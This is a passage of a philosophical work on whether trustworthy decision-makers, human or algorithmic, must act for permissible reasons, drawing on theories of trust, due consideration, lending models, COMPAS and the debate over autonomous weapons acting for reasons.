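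Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that people can have even in things without minds. To trust something in this sense is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will perform and to deflect questions about whether it will. Climbers trust their ropes in this way, and people trust the ground until an earthquake. After a driver swerved across the road and hit him, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought they had just as much goodwill towards him, but he could no longer stop worrying about what they would do.

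On this account, people can trust all three test cases by not questioning whether they will perform. Someone can have this attitude without ever having thought about the other person's motives, so it cannot require good ones. Learning of bad motives may still end it. A woman who learns why her employer behaves well may start to wonder what he will do next, and then she no longer trusts him in this sense. Nguyen thinks trust in a person's goodwill or responsiveness is a different form of trust that may accompany the unquestioning attitude, and he does not offer his account as a replacement for the others.

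The table gives the verdict on whether each person is trustworthy.

| Account | What it requires | Shopkeeper | Employer | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Willingness to perform, from any motive | Yes | Yes | No, too unpredictable |
| Hardin | An interest in the relationship that leads the person to take on the other's interests | Yes, with regular customers | No, if he acts only from fear | No |
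| Baier (usual reading) | Goodwill | No | No | No |
| Jones (2012) | Finding a compelling reason in the other's reliance | Probably not | No | No |
| Pettit (1995) | A desire for the good opinion of whoever is relying on the person | Probably not | Only if he wants the women's good opinion | No |
| Potter | A virtuous character | No | No | No |
| Hawley | Keeping one's commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes, on this occasion |
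| Nguyen | Nothing about motives | No bar to trust | No bar to trust | No bar to trust |

### How motives depend on the relationship

Kelsall thinks the social relationship between two people determines whether a trustworthy person needs any particular motive, so accounts that always require one overgeneralise. He argues that philosophers leave out this relationship when they analyse trust, as they usually do, as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another to do something. For example, John trusts Charlie to keep a secret, but he also trusts him *as a friend*.

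This would explain several of the disagreements in the table. A customer trusts the shopkeeper as a shopkeeper, and most people expect shopkeepers to want a profit. Anna trusts her friend as a friend, so it matters that the friend came for the drive and gave no thought to her. As O'Neill observed, a patient who trusts a doctor as a doctor does not need the doctor's affection. The employer's case is harder to judge. Fear of the law may be an acceptable motive if the women expect only lawful treatment from him, but not if they also expect him to regard them as equals.

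The permissible-reasons condition also varies with the role. Acting on any relevant consideration that the role does not exclude satisfies it, even if that consideration is not the one motive that suits the relationship.

For a loan officer, goodwill can even be an excluded reason. If she approves a friend's loan out of fondness, she has ample goodwill toward the friend but violates the condition. Baier's account could still apply to her if goodwill meant a general concern that every applicant get a fair assessment, rather than the personal liking that people often mean by the word.

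### Choices that nobody foresaw

Baier stressed that trust involves discretion, and Shemmer asks how a trustworthy person should use it. When Limor asks Deedee to deliver a package, Limor's instructions cannot cover everything that might happen. The family may have moved to Dubai, or a frightened child may open the door and say that her parents never came home.

Shemmer describes a case in which Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks Deedee to deliver expensive flowers to a man in Jerusalem, and he dies before they arrive. Deedee can no longer carry out the original task and has promised nothing about this situation. Shemmer argues that she should still do what Limor would have wanted her to do to achieve Limor's aim, if Limor had thought about the situation. For example, she could give the flowers to the man's children or to a charity. It would be untrustworthy to throw them away and go to the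 cinema because she felt like it.

Acting for Limor's good is also the wrong standard. If Limor asks for a yogurt with 3% fat and the shop has only fat-free and 5%, Deedee should not buy the fat-free one for health reasons when she knows that Limor dislikes it. But a person's wishes can be foolish, so Shemmer refines the standard. Suppose a woman at a party is already drunk when she gives her car keys to a friend, and demands them back at the end, when she is even drunker. The friend should ask how far the woman would have wanted others to correct her judgement in such a case. She would probably have wanted her friend to keep the keys.

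The standard also has a limit, because some wishes are too demanding. Deedee may refuse to drive 40 miles if she agreed to drive three and would have refused the longer trip from the start. But her reason cannot be that she dislikes doing things for people who live in Japan. Shemmer excludes refusals that discriminate against the person who trusted her, since someone with that attitude entered the relationship in bad faith.

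Shemmer argues that these demands still leave some discretion, but that it is "epistemic", meaning that there is a standard but it is often hard to know what it requires. Deedee can reasonably reach any of several conclusions about what Limor would have wanted, and Limor should be forgiving if Deedee guesses wrong. But Deedee may not choose arbitrarily. She is free to follow her own preferences only among options that would please Limor equally, or when Limor would have wanted her to use her own judgement.

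Discretion therefore limits a person's acceptable reasons more than the original task does. Suppose the profit-minded shopkeeper also delivers groceries and has run out of the flour a customer ordered. Profit was a harmless reason for charging her the right price. But if he chooses the substitute with the highest margin, knowing that she would prefer another, he is no longer acting as she would have wanted. The profit motive is acceptable only where his commitment fixes what he must do, without leaving it to his judgement. Deciding whether a borderline applicant qualifies for a loan requires this kind of judgement.

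Applying Shemmer's standard to the loan officer requires deciding who is trusting her. He describes what trustworthiness requires and leaves open whether morality requires a person to be trustworthy. In one of his examples, a gangster's henchman cannot carry out a murder as planned. Telling the police would be the moral thing to do, but it would not be trustworthy towards the gangster. Similarly, if a bigoted manager trusts an officer to refuse loans to foreigners, she might be trustworthy towards him by making decisions based on applicants' nationality.

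For this reason the permissible-reasons condition has to be about trustworthiness towards the decision-subject, or towards the public the role serves. The applicant wants the loan, but she trusts the officer to assess her application fairly. On Shemmer's standard, the wishes that matter are her wishes about how to carry out that assessment, so the officer doesn't have to do whatever she wants.

### Which accounts support the condition

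Potter's account gives the clearest support in the table to the negative form of the condition, which rules out excluded reasons. On that account, a virtuous person's responses must fit with justice, and a just lender would not decide on the basis of ethnicity. The goodwill account does not imply the negative form, because the employer who gives women easier work acts from goodwill but also acts on their sex. Hardin's account does not imply it either, since the employer with the daydreams passes Hardin's test. Jones excludes ill will and indifference, but a role might exclude other considerations too.

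A lender's role can limit the reasons on which it may act. If applicants count on a lender to ignore ethnicity, then on Jones's account a trustworthy lender treats their reliance as a reason to ignore it. Hawley's account has a similar result, although she is indifferent to motives. A lender that promises to ignore ethnicity has made a commitment about its own reasons, and it breaks that commitment whenever ethnicity influences a decision, even if the outcome would otherwise have been the same. On her account, the restriction comes from the content of the commitment, so it would not apply to a lender that had made no such commitment, either explicitly or through its role.

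More of the accounts bear on the positive form, which requires some permissible reason to play a part. Hardin, Baier, Jones, Pettit and Potter require the trusted person to act on, or at least be responsive to, something of an approved kind. Their accounts therefore exclude the friend who acts on a whim, and would presumably exclude an officer who tosses a coin for no good reason. But they support the positive form only where the approved motive is also permissible in the role. It may not be, as with the officer who approves her friend's loan out of fondness. Shemmer partly supports both forms by excluding arbitrary choices and discriminatory refusals, but only where the original instructions don't settle what to do.

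Baier, Jones and Potter also ask for more than permissibility. Profit is a permissible reason for a shopkeeper to charge fair prices, yet he fails Baier's and Potter's tests and probably Jones's. The employer who fears the courts may also satisfy the condition, because obeying the law is a permissible reason to treat his staff properly, and while the fear lasts his sexism does not affect how he treats them. If the women are still right not to trust him, it must be because of what he would do without the threat of sanctions or because of his attitude towards them, and the condition covers neither, since it applies only to the reasons behind his actual decisions.

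Most of these accounts require a trustworthy person to have certain reasons, but they disagree about which ones. Hawley, Nguyen and the risk-assessment views set no general restriction on her reasons. So appealing to what philosophers mean by trust is not enough to show that decision-makers must act for permissible reasons.

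## The argument that trustworthiness requires permissible reasons

A better argument for the permissible-reasons condition starts from what decision-makers owe the people they judge. It has four premises:

1. Someone who trusts a decision-maker counts on it for the treatment she is entitled to.
2. People are entitled to decisions made on certain grounds, and not only to certain outcomes.
3. Whoever decides on excluded grounds, or on no grounds at all, fails to give people this, even when the outcome is right.
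4. None of this depends on the decision-maker being human.

If all four premises are true, loan officers and credit models deserve applicants' trust only if they decide on permissible grounds. The conclusion is about a decision-maker's general practice. An officer who once lets an accent sway her has failed one applicant, but there is no exact number of such lapses at which she becomes untrustworthy.

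Grant, Behrends and Basl provide most of the support for the premises about grounds. They write about duty rather than trust, so the argument needs its opening premise to connect the two.

### What an applicant counts on

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* distinguishes counting on someone from trusting them. Counting on someone means being vulnerable to their choices. Students count on a professor to grade their work impartially, even if they distrust him. Citizens count on the police and the courts for peace, security and justice because they have no feasible alternative.

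The opening premise states only what an applicant's trust is about and leaves open what else trust involves. Even philosophers who set no requirement on motives could accept it, such as Hawley, who ties trust to commitments, and Walker, who ties it to what others are entitled to expect.

People sometimes trust others to do things they are not entitled to expect of them. Kirton's navy veteran trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, and it is doubtful that he was entitled to expect this. An applicant might also trust a friendly lender to overlook her debts. If the lender assesses her fairly and refuses her, she may feel let down, but it is no less trustworthy as a lender. The premise is therefore plausible only for trust in a person or institution in a particular role, which is the kind at issue when a bank, an employer or a court makes a decision about someone.

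### Claims to grounds as well as outcomes

Grant and colleagues distinguish substantive claims from procedural ones. A substantive claim is a claim to a particular outcome, such as an innocent defendant's claim to an acquittal. A procedural claim concerns how the decision-maker reaches the outcome. A guilty defendant has no claim to an acquittal, but he still has a claim that the court weigh the evidence. Similarly, when forty people apply for one job, perhaps none has a claim to get it, but each has a claim that the employer consider her application properly.

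Scanlon allows for such claims in his work on inequality. He treats it as a distinct kind of wrong when members of a group that suffers discrimination do not "receive fair consideration for positions of advantage". According to a review of his book *Why Does Inequality Matter?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, procedural fairness is one part of his three-level answer to people who object to an inequality. The first level defends the institution, for instance by showing that a firm needs some highly paid posts to run efficiently. That defence does not answer a well-qualified candidate whom the firm never seriously considered. Since Scanlon also doubts that intentions in themselves make acts wrong, someone can believe in a claim to fair consideration without believing that they do.

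The law sometimes restricts the grounds for a decision too. According to *The European union general data protection regulation* (2025), the regulation forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similar effects if they rest on special categories of data, such as race. It allows exceptions for explicit consent and for reasons of substantial public interest. The rule applies whether or not the outcome was correct, but it is unclear how far it covers ordinary data that act as a proxy, such as the postcodes in Model B.

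In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending and had rated him a high risk. COMPAS's method is a trade secret. Loomis appealed, claiming a right to an individualised sentence and to an accurate and reliable process. His complaint was about procedure, so he could have made it even if he deserved exactly six years. The state's Supreme Court rejected his legal claim and upheld the sentence, which leaves open whether the complaint was morally sound.

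An opponent can accept that people have procedural claims and still regard them as a means to an end. On this view, people insist on fair consideration because it usually leads to the right result, so anyone who got the right result without it has lost nothing.

### Due consideration

Grant and colleagues think that such a person may have lost something, because decision-makers owe her due consideration as well as a correct answer. Due consideration involves evidential and practical duties. Evidential duties concern whether the facts a decision-maker relies on bear on the question and support the answer. Practical duties concern whether the decision-maker may rely on those facts, given the moral limits on what decision-makers do. These duties match the two requirements for a permissible reason, which must be relevant and must not be excluded.

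One example used in the argument is a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. If the defendant is guilty and the coin comes up for conviction, he gets the verdict that the evidence supports, but he can still complain that the judge never considered his case.

The opponent may say that the real trouble is risk, since a coin gives every innocent defendant an even chance of conviction. Removing the risk requires imagining a coin that always lands on the right verdict. If the judge knows this about the coin, she is deciding on excellent evidence. If she doesn't know, she is still reckless, even though the coin puts no defendant in danger. Her recklessness is a fault in how she decides, so the case does support the premise, though much of its force comes from the danger to innocent people.

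The illegal wiretap case avoids this difficulty. A recording that the police made unlawfully may be excellent evidence of guilt, so a judge who relies on it runs little risk of error and fulfils her evidential duties. But she breaks a practical duty not to use evidence obtained that way. However, the defendant's main grievance may be against the police, and one common reason for excluding such evidence is to discourage them from collecting it. If that is the only reason, the judge may owe the exclusion to the public rather than to the defendant.

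In the third case, a lender's model has learned to mark down every applicant named Aloysius because the few people of that name in its records happened to default. Nobody at the bank knows about this rule. A loan officer follows the score and refuses an Aloysius whose debts would have justified a refusal anyway. The decision still rests on something irrelevant, because his name has no bearing on whether he will repay. The officer bears no ill will towards people called Aloysius, and they have not suffered widespread discrimination. The case counts against opaque systems in particular because she cannot tell from the score whether she has given him due consideration.

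An opponent could explain each of these cases without the premise, but would need several explanations where Grant and colleagues need only one. The danger of punishing innocent people does not explain what is wrong with using good evidence from a wiretap, and police misconduct plays no part in Aloysius's case.

It is harder to say exactly which reasons a role excludes. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, report that programs like COMPAS mistakenly classify Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants. Many people have therefore argued for giving the programs access to race, which would probably improve outcomes. The programs could then apply different risk thresholds to different races or assess each race on its own track. If the role excludes every use of race as a reason, the argument rules out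 both methods, even if they would spare some Black defendants an undeserved score.

A defender of the argument need not go that far. Purves and Davis consider the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's view that separate tracks, unlike separate thresholds, do not amount to disparate treatment. One could exclude race as a ground for treating a defendant differently but still allow its use in interpreting other facts about him. An inspector could not then detect the excluded reason just by checking whether race is among the inputs, because only a particular use of race would be excluded.

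### Cases that nobody has seen yet

A second argument for the condition, independent of entitlement, is that people trust a decision-maker with future cases, but its record covers only past ones. Decisions made on many different grounds could produce the same record. The lender's two models agree on every past case, but they would disagree about a newcomer with few debts in a district that one of them marks down. An inspector could predict this from knowing what each model relied on, but not from their identical records.

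Reasons also guide people when their instructions don't cover a situation, and Shemmer thinks existing theories of trustworthiness have least to offer in these cases. If Deedee is delivering Limor's flowers because Limor wants to honour the man in Jerusalem, she still has some guidance after he dies, but she has none if her only reason is that Limor wrote down an address.

The obvious reply is that this makes reasons merely evidence of reliability. An applicant would care about a lender's reasons only because they indicate how it will treat her and people like her. If the lender could establish its reliability another way, such as by a very large test on a stable population, she would no longer need to know its reasons, and acting for permissible reasons would no longer be a condition of trustworthiness.

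In lending, such proof is hard to get. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. Its records are therefore least informative about the applicants with most reason to complain. Competent officers can also reasonably disagree about borderline applications, which have no established correct answer. In these cases, we can expect an officer only to weigh the relevant facts sensibly, and testing whether she does so reliably already means testing her grounds for the decision.

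Anyone who gives this reply also has to specify the cases in which the lender must be reliable. If only actual applicants count, and the pattern in the city never changes, then Model B is as reliable as Model A. But if an indebted applicant had paid off her debts and stayed at the same address, Model A would have approved her and Model B would still have refused her. Counting this against Model B's reliability means counting hypothetical cases as well as actual ones. The more hypothetical cases count, the less the demand for reliability differs from a demand that the lender respond to debts and ignore ethnicity, because a model that gave the right answer however the facts varied would have to be sensitive to the facts that make it right.

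So the reply succeeds only if reliability means reliability over a fixed range of cases with known answers. A program that checks whether a form is complete may need only this kind of reliability. Someone who says that only reliability in actual cases matters for loans rejects the argument from unseen cases. A defender of the condition must then argue from what the applicant is entitled to.

### Justification without motivating reasons

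Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) pose the most serious challenge to the claim that a right outcome is not enough. In *Justifiability and AI*, they hold that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand it. On their account, justifying a model means giving normative reasons for what it does, in the form of an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They think motivating reasons are unnecessary and, in complex models, unobtainable.

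One example in the argument is a patient, Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom can reasonably demand a moral justification for his place in the queue, based on factors such as how much he needs the kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed. A technical account of how the algorithm calculated his place would not provide this.

Babic and colleagues point out that people trust paracetamol although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials and a regulator they believe cares about safety. This is compatible with the permissible-reasons condition, which requires a decision-maker to have permissible grounds but does not settle whether the applicant must understand them before she can trust the decision. The comparison is also limited because a drug does not decide what anyone is entitled to.

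Their analogy with appeals courts is a stronger objection. An American appeals court typically checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound, but not what actually moved her. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may favour the police too much, but this does not matter legally if her written reasons are sound. She may not know her true reasons herself. They conclude that what matters is whether the decision is justifiable and justified, not why she made it.

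In a footnote, they make an exception for evidence that the judge took a bribe, which they accept would be relevant. They call this case extreme, but if only the quality of the stated reasons matters, it is hard to see why it should be an exception at all, since a bribed judge can write a sound opinion. A defender of the condition can explain both the rule and the exception. Courts have practical grounds for not examining motives, because motives are hard to establish and examining them would make appeals endless, but a proven bribe removes the difficulty. These grounds support letting a ruling stand without showing that the judge is trustworthy. A defendant who learned of her partiality would have good reason to want a different judge at his next trial.

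Babic and colleagues accept that people want to know one another's motivations to decide whether to trust them in future. They think it is a mistake to extend this to machines, which generally have no motivations that we can easily discern and are "only useful or not useful". But a machine can lack motivations and still have operative reasons. Model B's use of postcodes is as informative about how it will treat the next applicant as a loan officer's prejudice would be.

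A defender of the argument can also borrow an example from its opponents. A simple, transparent algorithm manages a queue for donated organs using socially accepted factors, but it also reduces a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. The opponents use this example to show that understanding an algorithm is not enough for trust, since anyone who learned of the arbitrary rule would stop trusting it. The example also suggests that trust depends on the grounds for a decision. The opponents instead attribute the loss of trust to the unreliability of the process, and the rule does reduce some patients' chance of a fair allocation.

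Suppose, though, that every patient with a red sports car happens to have a heart condition that the algorithm otherwise ignores, and that this condition should lower his place by exactly as much as the algorithm lowers it for the car. Every patient then gets the right place. If people should still trust the algorithm less, mistaken placements cannot be the reason. Many people would probably still object to the rule, although some of them may be worried that a future patient with a red sports car won't have the condition.

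### Two models, one justification

Babic and colleagues say that a justification can appeal to the process behind a decision, its outcomes, or both, and they expect the right choice to vary with the context. In one version of Tom's queue, 50 young, healthy Black patients are waiting with 50 older white patients in poor health, and the algorithm places every white patient ahead of every Black one. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how Tom's place could be justifiable, but they say one could argue that it was if coin flips had produced the same order. They doubt that chance is ordinarily the right way to distribute organs, but the comparison makes sense only if the grounds for an order can affect whether it is justified.

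The same choice arises with the lender's two models. The bank can defend both by citing the applicants' debts if only outcomes count, but it must also justify Model B's use of postcodes if the process counts. Babic and colleagues mention the view that a patient's race, ethnicity or religion should never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. A bank that takes this view of loans cannot defend Model B, and it cannot know that it has excluded these traits until it finds out what the model relies on. When justifiability covers process in this way, it includes the negative form of the permissible-reasons condition.

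*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* argues for considering a system's process as well as its outcomes. Outcomes can show whether the system distributes benefits and burdens unequally, but discrimination also depends on how the system treats people. Outcomes alone do not reveal, for example, whether it discounted some people's interests in reaching its result.

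Anyone who rejects the premise about right outcomes must therefore say that only outcomes matter, and so that an applicant any good lender would have refused has nothing to complain about. The defender can answer that Model B's refusal was justifiable, in Gardner's sense, but not justified.

This will not persuade someone who thinks that justifiability is enough for trustworthiness. But if the applicant was entitled to have the bank assess her finances, she has a real complaint, because the bank never did so and would have sent the same letter to a neighbour who owed nothing. Her complaint is smaller than that of someone whom a bank wrongly refuses, since she would not have got the loan anyway.

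Babic and colleagues also identify a problem that the condition does not cover. In their example, a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and later discovers that it refused Black patients four times as often as white ones. If it did so because Black patients' illness was harder to identify, the hospital should reconsider its commitment to treating the sickest first, even though sickness is a permissible ground. A trustworthy system may therefore need acceptable outcomes as well as permissible reasons. This is consistent with the condition, which is proposed only as a necessary one.

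### When a person has the last word

According to a companion argument about systems that make recommendations to a person, justifiability serves every purpose for which people want transparency (access to how a system reached its answer) at least as well as transparency does. For example, one program might recommend a treatment and a second might set out the considerations in favour of that treatment, whether or not the first program used them. A doctor can check these considerations against what she knows about her patient.

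Learning how the first program works could be less helpful. Suppose it recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because of the patient's ethnicity. In his case, ethnicity is a proxy for something that does matter. He sees little point in living without the food he shares with his community, and chemotherapy would stop him enjoying it. If palliative care is best for him, it would be a mistake for him to refuse it because of how the program chose it.

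The defender of the condition can agree. The patient's treatment is judged by his own good, and he makes the choice himself. An applicant for a loan has no such choice, and the bank judges her for its own purposes. The reasons for excluding ethnicity as a ground are much stronger in her case.

The argument also applies to lending. Suppose a banker requires a credit score of 700 from everyone. The program that advises her uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants, but no Indian applicant scores between 700 and 710. According to the companion argument, her decisions are procedurally fair whatever the program does, because she applies the same standard to everyone.

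This, too, is compatible with the condition if the banker really makes the judgement, because the operative reasons are then hers. If she glances at a plausible paragraph and follows the recommendation, the decision rests on the program's grounds. Checking paragraphs one at a time would also miss some unfairness. A bank might refuse one applicant with a score of 680 out of caution, and approve another with the same score because it is willing to take risks. Either reason would be acceptable if the bank applied it to everybody.

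Supporters of justifiability recognise this problem and recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent. Such an audit could expose the lender with two standards, but it would not expose Model B, because its refusals all fit the same stated rule about debts.

### Software that feels no contempt

The argument does not carry over from people to software if contempt explains why it is wrong to decide on excluded grounds. A bigoted loan officer seems to wrong applicants because she holds them in contempt, but Model B feels no contempt for anyone, and perhaps nobody at the bank wishes the people in the marked-down districts any harm.

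But people can decide on excluded grounds without contempt. Gardner's gym owner turns foreigners away without sharing his customers' prejudice, and a judge who relies on an illegal wiretap may care only about convicting the guilty. A human officer who acts with contempt commits a further wrong that a model cannot, but an applicant judged on excluded grounds without contempt is still denied the assessment she was entitled to.

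A deeper problem is that software has no duties. A credit model cannot owe anyone consideration, so it cannot fail in that duty. The defender replies that the duty falls on whoever adopts the procedure. The bank owed its applicants due consideration before it had a computer, and it could not have escaped this duty by sending their files to a contractor who decided by tossing coins.

*Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* offers an account of trustworthiness that fits this reply. An institution is trustworthy in some domain if it is competent there and "non-accidentally responsive" to the fact that someone is counting on it. An institution can meet the second requirement without having motives of its own, but its mechanisms and incentives must ensure, to a satisfactory degree, that its representatives act as people count on them to.

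The main example is the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes such as stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry found its supervision inadequate. On this account, an institution that gives its officials many opportunities to break the rules is less trustworthy, even if none of them does so. By the same reasoning, a bank that never checks what its models rely on is less trustworthy, even if they all happen to rely on debts.

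If the duty belongs to the bank, the argument establishes something about the bank's trustworthiness rather than the model's. The bank does not fulfil this duty merely by adopting Model B for a permissible reason, namely that the model predicts repayment, because a procedure adopted for a good reason can still rely on an excluded one. An employer may have sound business reasons for handing recruitment to an agency, but if the agency rejects women for being women, applicants are still losing the job because of their sex. A bank that took reasonable care and missed the problem may deserve no blame, but its lending decisions do not deserve applicants' trust until it finds and corrects the fault.

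This version of the argument does not require the model to have motivations. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* defends the related position that a system's lack of motivation does not rule out explaining its decisions in the way the law requires. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, have raised the further question of whether software could itself act for reasons.

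For some decisions, it may matter that a human makes them. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on criminal sentencing, argues that condemning the offender is a valuable part of a sentence, and that using an algorithm threatens this value even if the algorithm only advises the judge and matches human decision-making capacities. If that is right, a sentence could rest on entirely permissible grounds and still lack something it ought to have. The premise that nothing depends on being human would then need an exception for sentencing. Lending seems to need no such exception, because a bank can refuse someone over her debts without condemning her.

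## Whether a machine can act for reasons

If the bank has the duty to consider applicants properly, a credit model can be unworthy of their trust without having motives of its own. But the model's decisions must still rest on considerations of some kind, and some philosophers think software cannot act on considerations at all. They have argued this most fully about weapons.

### Weapons that cannot kill for the right reasons

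Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, ask what could be wrong with a weapon that chooses its own targets. The machine they have in mind may make decisions that baffle its builders, but it can do nothing outside its narrow task, so it could not play chess or diagnose an illness. They find most objections to such weapons unsatisfying. Engineers may be able to fix poor targeting, and some other objections would apply equally to driverless cars, which many people welcome. Robert Sparrow's well-known objection is that nobody could justly be blamed for the machine's mistakes, but this loses its force if the machine makes none.

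They offer two objections that do not depend on the current state of the technology. One is that machines cannot make moral judgements. The philosopher John McDowell held that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows, because applying the rules mechanically will eventually give an answer that seems wrong. If a computer can only follow instructions its programmers spelled out, it cannot have that knowledge. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post about the paper, replies that machine learning may avoid the problem, since a learning system infers its own principles from many examples. Credit models already work like this. The reply shows that nobody has to write the rules down, but it does not show that the system has learned to judge well.

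The other objection would apply even to a machine that behaved better than soldiers do. People at war make empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical mistakes, such as reacting a moment too late. They also make moral mistakes, in which they know the facts but weigh them wrongly. A machine may make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that making fewer mistakes counts in the machine's favour, but they think a just war also requires whoever does the killing to do it for the right reasons. On the theories of action they consider, a machine cannot do this because it lacks the mental states that acting for a reason requires, and this counts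 morally against letting it decide whom to kill.

The requirement to kill for the right reasons comes from the just war tradition, in which Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct. Purves and colleagues support it with two imagined soldiers. One kills out of racial hatred. Even if he attacked only legitimate targets, so that only his motives were at issue, many people would be disturbed to have him in the army. The other is a sociopath, who they suppose cannot appreciate moral reasons. He might kill exactly the people a good soldier would kill, but he would see nothing morally serious in doing so. They think an autonomous weapon is like him in this respect. Armies may let in a few sociopaths because screening is imperfect, but adopting autonomous weapons would be like deciding to send large numbers of sociopaths to war.

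Purves and colleagues argue that soldiers' private motives matter even though soldiers act for the state, since people still care why a police officer acts as she does on the job. They also imagine a state whose official policy is to deploy racist soldiers, whose motives nobody could then dismiss as private.

Part of the unease about these soldiers may come from what they seem likely to do next. A man who kills out of hatred might well go on killing after the enemy has surrendered, and this suspicion is hard to put aside even when we are told that he won't. A machine has no hatred to restrain. If the only trouble with the soldiers is their future conduct, the comparison is a reason to distrust machines only when machines are unreliable too.

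Purves and colleagues do not call for an absolute ban, because they think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection. They accept that the objection counts against a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, since it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine makes no choice. They still grant that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement. Their objection is to machines that make life-and-death decisions, and they hope it does not apply to driverless cars. Refusing a loan is not a life-and-death decision, so a critic of credit models would have to show separately that lenders must decide for the right reasons. One way to do this is to argue that applicants are entitled to have their finances assessed.

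### A machine with no reasons has no bad ones

Two of the three philosophers later acknowledged a difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone who cares about motives should welcome the machines.

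Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further and says he would rather deploy a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. He thinks a concern with reasons favours human soldiers only if they are ideal, and that even then one could argue for machines because they preserve human life. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also thinks the original argument is unsound, even though that argument allows for the possibility that machines might one day make moral decisions as well as people do.

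Model B uses an excluded consideration even though it has no prejudice. This weakens an argument a bank could borrow from Young, that applicants are safer with a model because, unlike some loan officers, it is not prejudiced.

The dispute over weapons also shows why the permissible-reasons condition needs a modest notion of a reason. If software never has reasons, every credit model automatically satisfies the negative form, because it cannot act on an excluded reason, and automatically fails the positive form. Model A and Model B would get the same verdict, although one relies on debts and the other on postcodes. Someone who denies that software can have reasons in the full sense must describe this difference in other terms or hold that it does not matter.

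Skerker and colleagues try to rescue the objection to autonomous weapons by arguing that machines cannot understand the value of human life. In their view, soldiers have given up a right not to be attacked in return for permission to attack enemies who have done the same. Soldiers give up this right only to agents who can bear duties, which requires that understanding. People have it because they have projects of their own and know that they will die. A machine might obey the rules of war perfectly, but it could not grasp why they differ from the rules of a game. An officer who deploys it therefore wrongs its targets, they argue, just as he would by sending trained dogs or children to kill them.

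Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine might follow the rules of war as well overall as human soldiers do without having any grasp of morality. Following the rules well depends on several abilities, and the machine might match soldiers because it sees better and reacts faster. This is their reply to the natural objection that a machine able to follow the rules would already have whatever moral agency requires.

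On this account, a soldier must have the capacity to act for moral reasons but need not use it. The racist soldier presumably has that capacity, so the account gives no grounds for objecting to him. A bigoted loan officer can also assess applicants on their finances, but she doesn't, and that is why they shouldn't trust her. An argument from capacity may therefore support having a human make the decision, but it cannot show that the decision must rest on permissible reasons. Lending also has no obvious counterpart to a soldier's agreement to be attacked.

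In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) also consider what would follow if machines acquired minds. They start from the plausible thought that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. This worry recedes if robots become sophisticated enough, but they may then have moral standing, which would make it doubtful whether anyone may create them to do our bidding. They conclude that programming machines to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult whether or not the machines are conscious. For a bank, this means that a more human-like model would not simply be safer, because a system with interests of its own would raise questions about how the bank treats the system as well as applicants.

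### Reasons why and reasons for which

In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) applies to machines the distinction between what explains an action and what the agent acted on. Oversleeping may be a reason *why* someone missed a lecture, but it is a reason *for which* they do something only if they act on it, for instance by going to the doctor.

There are reasons why a robot behaves as it does. Sandis divides them into structuring causes, which lie in how people programmed it, and triggering causes, which lie in its surroundings. For a credit model, the structuring cause would be the fitting procedure that gave each input its weight, and the triggering cause would be the arrival of a particular application. Together these causes can completely explain a refusal, but they leave open whether the machine acts in light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does. Sandis thinks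 this question matters because machines that make important decisions for people should make them for reasons.

The credit model seems to have no reasons of this kind. It gives a lower score to someone with large debts, but it does not take the debts to favour refusing her, because it has no attitudes about what favours what. The case is less clear for a language model that reads the application and the bank's lending policy, writes several paragraphs of working, and then recommends a refusal. It may write that the applicant's debts count against her. Whether it thereby takes the debts to count against her depends on what it is to have that attitude, and theories of action disagree about this.

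### Beliefs and desires with content

On the view most closely associated with Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief cause her action in the right way. A loan officer wants to avoid bad loans and believes that an applicant's debts make him likely to default, so she refuses him. Both states have content, since her belief is about his debts and her desire is about the bank's loans. Other philosophers say that she must also, or instead, take the debts to be a reason. Scanlon, for example, treats this as a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of what. Purves and colleagues rely on both kinds of theory and think that machines have none of these attitudes.

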